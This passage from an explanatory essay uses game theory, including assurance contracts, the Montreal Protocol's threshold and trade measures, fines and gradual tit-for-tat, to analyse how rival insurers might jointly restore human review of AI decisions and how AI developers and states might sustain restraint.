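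A contract between insurers would need an independent auditor and a serious penalty. If each insurer owed the other damages for a breach, the two debts would cancel out when both breached, so the contract would impose only a conditional penalty. Each could instead deposit more than 3 with a third party, which would keep the deposit of any insurer that dropped its reviewers. The insurers might also need permission from competition authorities.

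In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract to remove the equilibrium in which nobody signs. If the agreement fails, an organiser pays everyone who signed. With a payment of 0.2, as in the last row of the table, an insurer that signs alone gets 3.2 instead of 3. Signing is then strictly better whatever the other insurer does, so both sign and the organiser pays nothing. The organiser could even charge each insurer a fee of 1, and each would still get 5 from a successful agreement.

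This promise is much cheaper to back than the fund's guarantee, because an insurer whose contract fails hasn't yet hired anyone or lost any customers. If the insurers doubt that the organiser will pay, they still have the ordinary contract, which is worth signing if there is some chance of success. The organiser's risk is that if one of ten insurers prefers the race, it will refuse to sign, and the organiser will owe money to the other nine. A trade body that offered such a contract for human review would therefore need to know its members well and exclude companies that signed only to collect the payment.

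The pledge that Anthropic made in June, to slow down if every rival did, has the condition of an all-or-nothing contract without the enforcement.

### The Montreal Protocol

Countries have combined a threshold with a penalty for staying out. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade measures made countries want to join once enough others had.

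An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts work together. Ten countries decide whether to join. Each member's cuts are worth 1 to every other country and cost the member 2, after counting its own benefit. Without trade measures, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Every country does best by staying out, although each would gain 7 if all joined.

Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading with each other, and each country loses 0.5 for every trading partner it loses. If k of the other nine countries join, a country gains k − 6.5 by joining rather than staying out, so it joins if at least seven others do. The trade measures have turned the game into a stag hunt, but nobody joining is still an equilibrium.

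A threshold of eight members protects countries that ratify early, because they owe nothing until the treaty takes effect. Once it does, every member has at least seven partners and prefers to stay in. If seven others have ratified, the eighth country gains 4 by ratifying. Ratifying is therefore weakly dominant, as signing was for the insurers. With the threshold but no trade measures, no more than eight countries would join, and each would prefer to be one of the two left out.

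Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, so its trade measures no longer excluded any of them. Wealthier members also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones replace the chemicals. This case was easier than human review because few companies produced the chemicals, customs officers could inspect shipments, and the American government had estimated that the country would gain from its own cuts even if no other country made any.

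Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, might provide the equivalent of the trade measures. They could agree to deal only with insurers that had passed an audit of their review, with the agreement taking effect once most of the industry had signed up. Hassabis's proposed watchdog would also control access to a market, but it wouldn't need such a threshold, because one large country can impose the rule by itself.

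### Fines and threats

A fine above 3 on every insurer without effective review makes restraint dominant and requires neither a fund nor an agreement. Only racers pay it, so if it works, the only cost is that of inspecting every insurer. If the insurers think the regulator will catch only half of all racers, the fine has to exceed 6. An expected fine of only 2 leaves joint racing as an equilibrium but still helps by lowering the belief threshold from 75 to 25 per cent. South Korea's requirement for human oversight and Amodei's proposed legal waiting period could both work this way if the penalties are large enough.

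A rule for everyone also restricts parties with a good reason to act differently. Diamond and Dybvig find a similar problem when banks stop runs by suspending withdrawals. Suspension works perfectly if the bank knows how many people will need their money, but otherwise some of them can't get it. Likewise, an insurer would have to keep paying its reviewers even if its AI system made fewer mistakes than they did.

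Rival states have no regulator above them, but they can threaten each other. Fudenberg and Koh cite work by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026) on how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. The threat lowers both T and P, as a fine does, if each state would carry it out even if it were racing too. But each state would have to find the other's project in time, and might doubt that its rival would risk a war to stop it.

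### Restraint in small steps

Insurers that can't rely on a fund, a court or a regulator can restore review a little at a time. Firm A might begin by reviewing rejected claims above £100,000, and lower the limit each year if Firm B does the same.

Suppose full restraint takes ten yearly steps, each with a tenth of the effect on payoffs. The belief threshold for each step stays the same, but if Firm B doesn't respond to the first step, Firm A loses 0.3 instead of 3 and can stop there.

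Suppose both insurers are racing, and Firm B will either match Firm A from the first year or never restrain. Firm A gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before. Restoring full review at once is worth trying if Firm A sees at least a 9 per cent chance that Firm B will match it. If Firm A restores review in ten yearly steps instead, a 1.5 per cent chance is enough. But full restraint then arrives nine years later, so if Firm B does match it, Firm A's total gain is about 19.5 instead of 30.

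Small steps make a race easier to leave, but they don't remove it as an equilibrium. If one insurer is certain that the other will never respond, even its first step is wasted. Each insurer also has to see what the other has done before it takes the next step.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar approach for AI agents, called gradual tit-for-tat, in which each agent roughly mirrors how cooperative the other has been. It argues that full cooperation is often hard to reach, but partial cooperation can still be much better than none. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research could be a first step of this kind if rivals matched it.

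Insurers can restore human review in small steps, one class of claims at a time. However, the calculation assumes that a tenth of the review brings a tenth of the benefit. If clients reward only insurers that review every rejection, the early steps cost money and bring in no business, so the insurers would do better to restore full review together under a binding contract.
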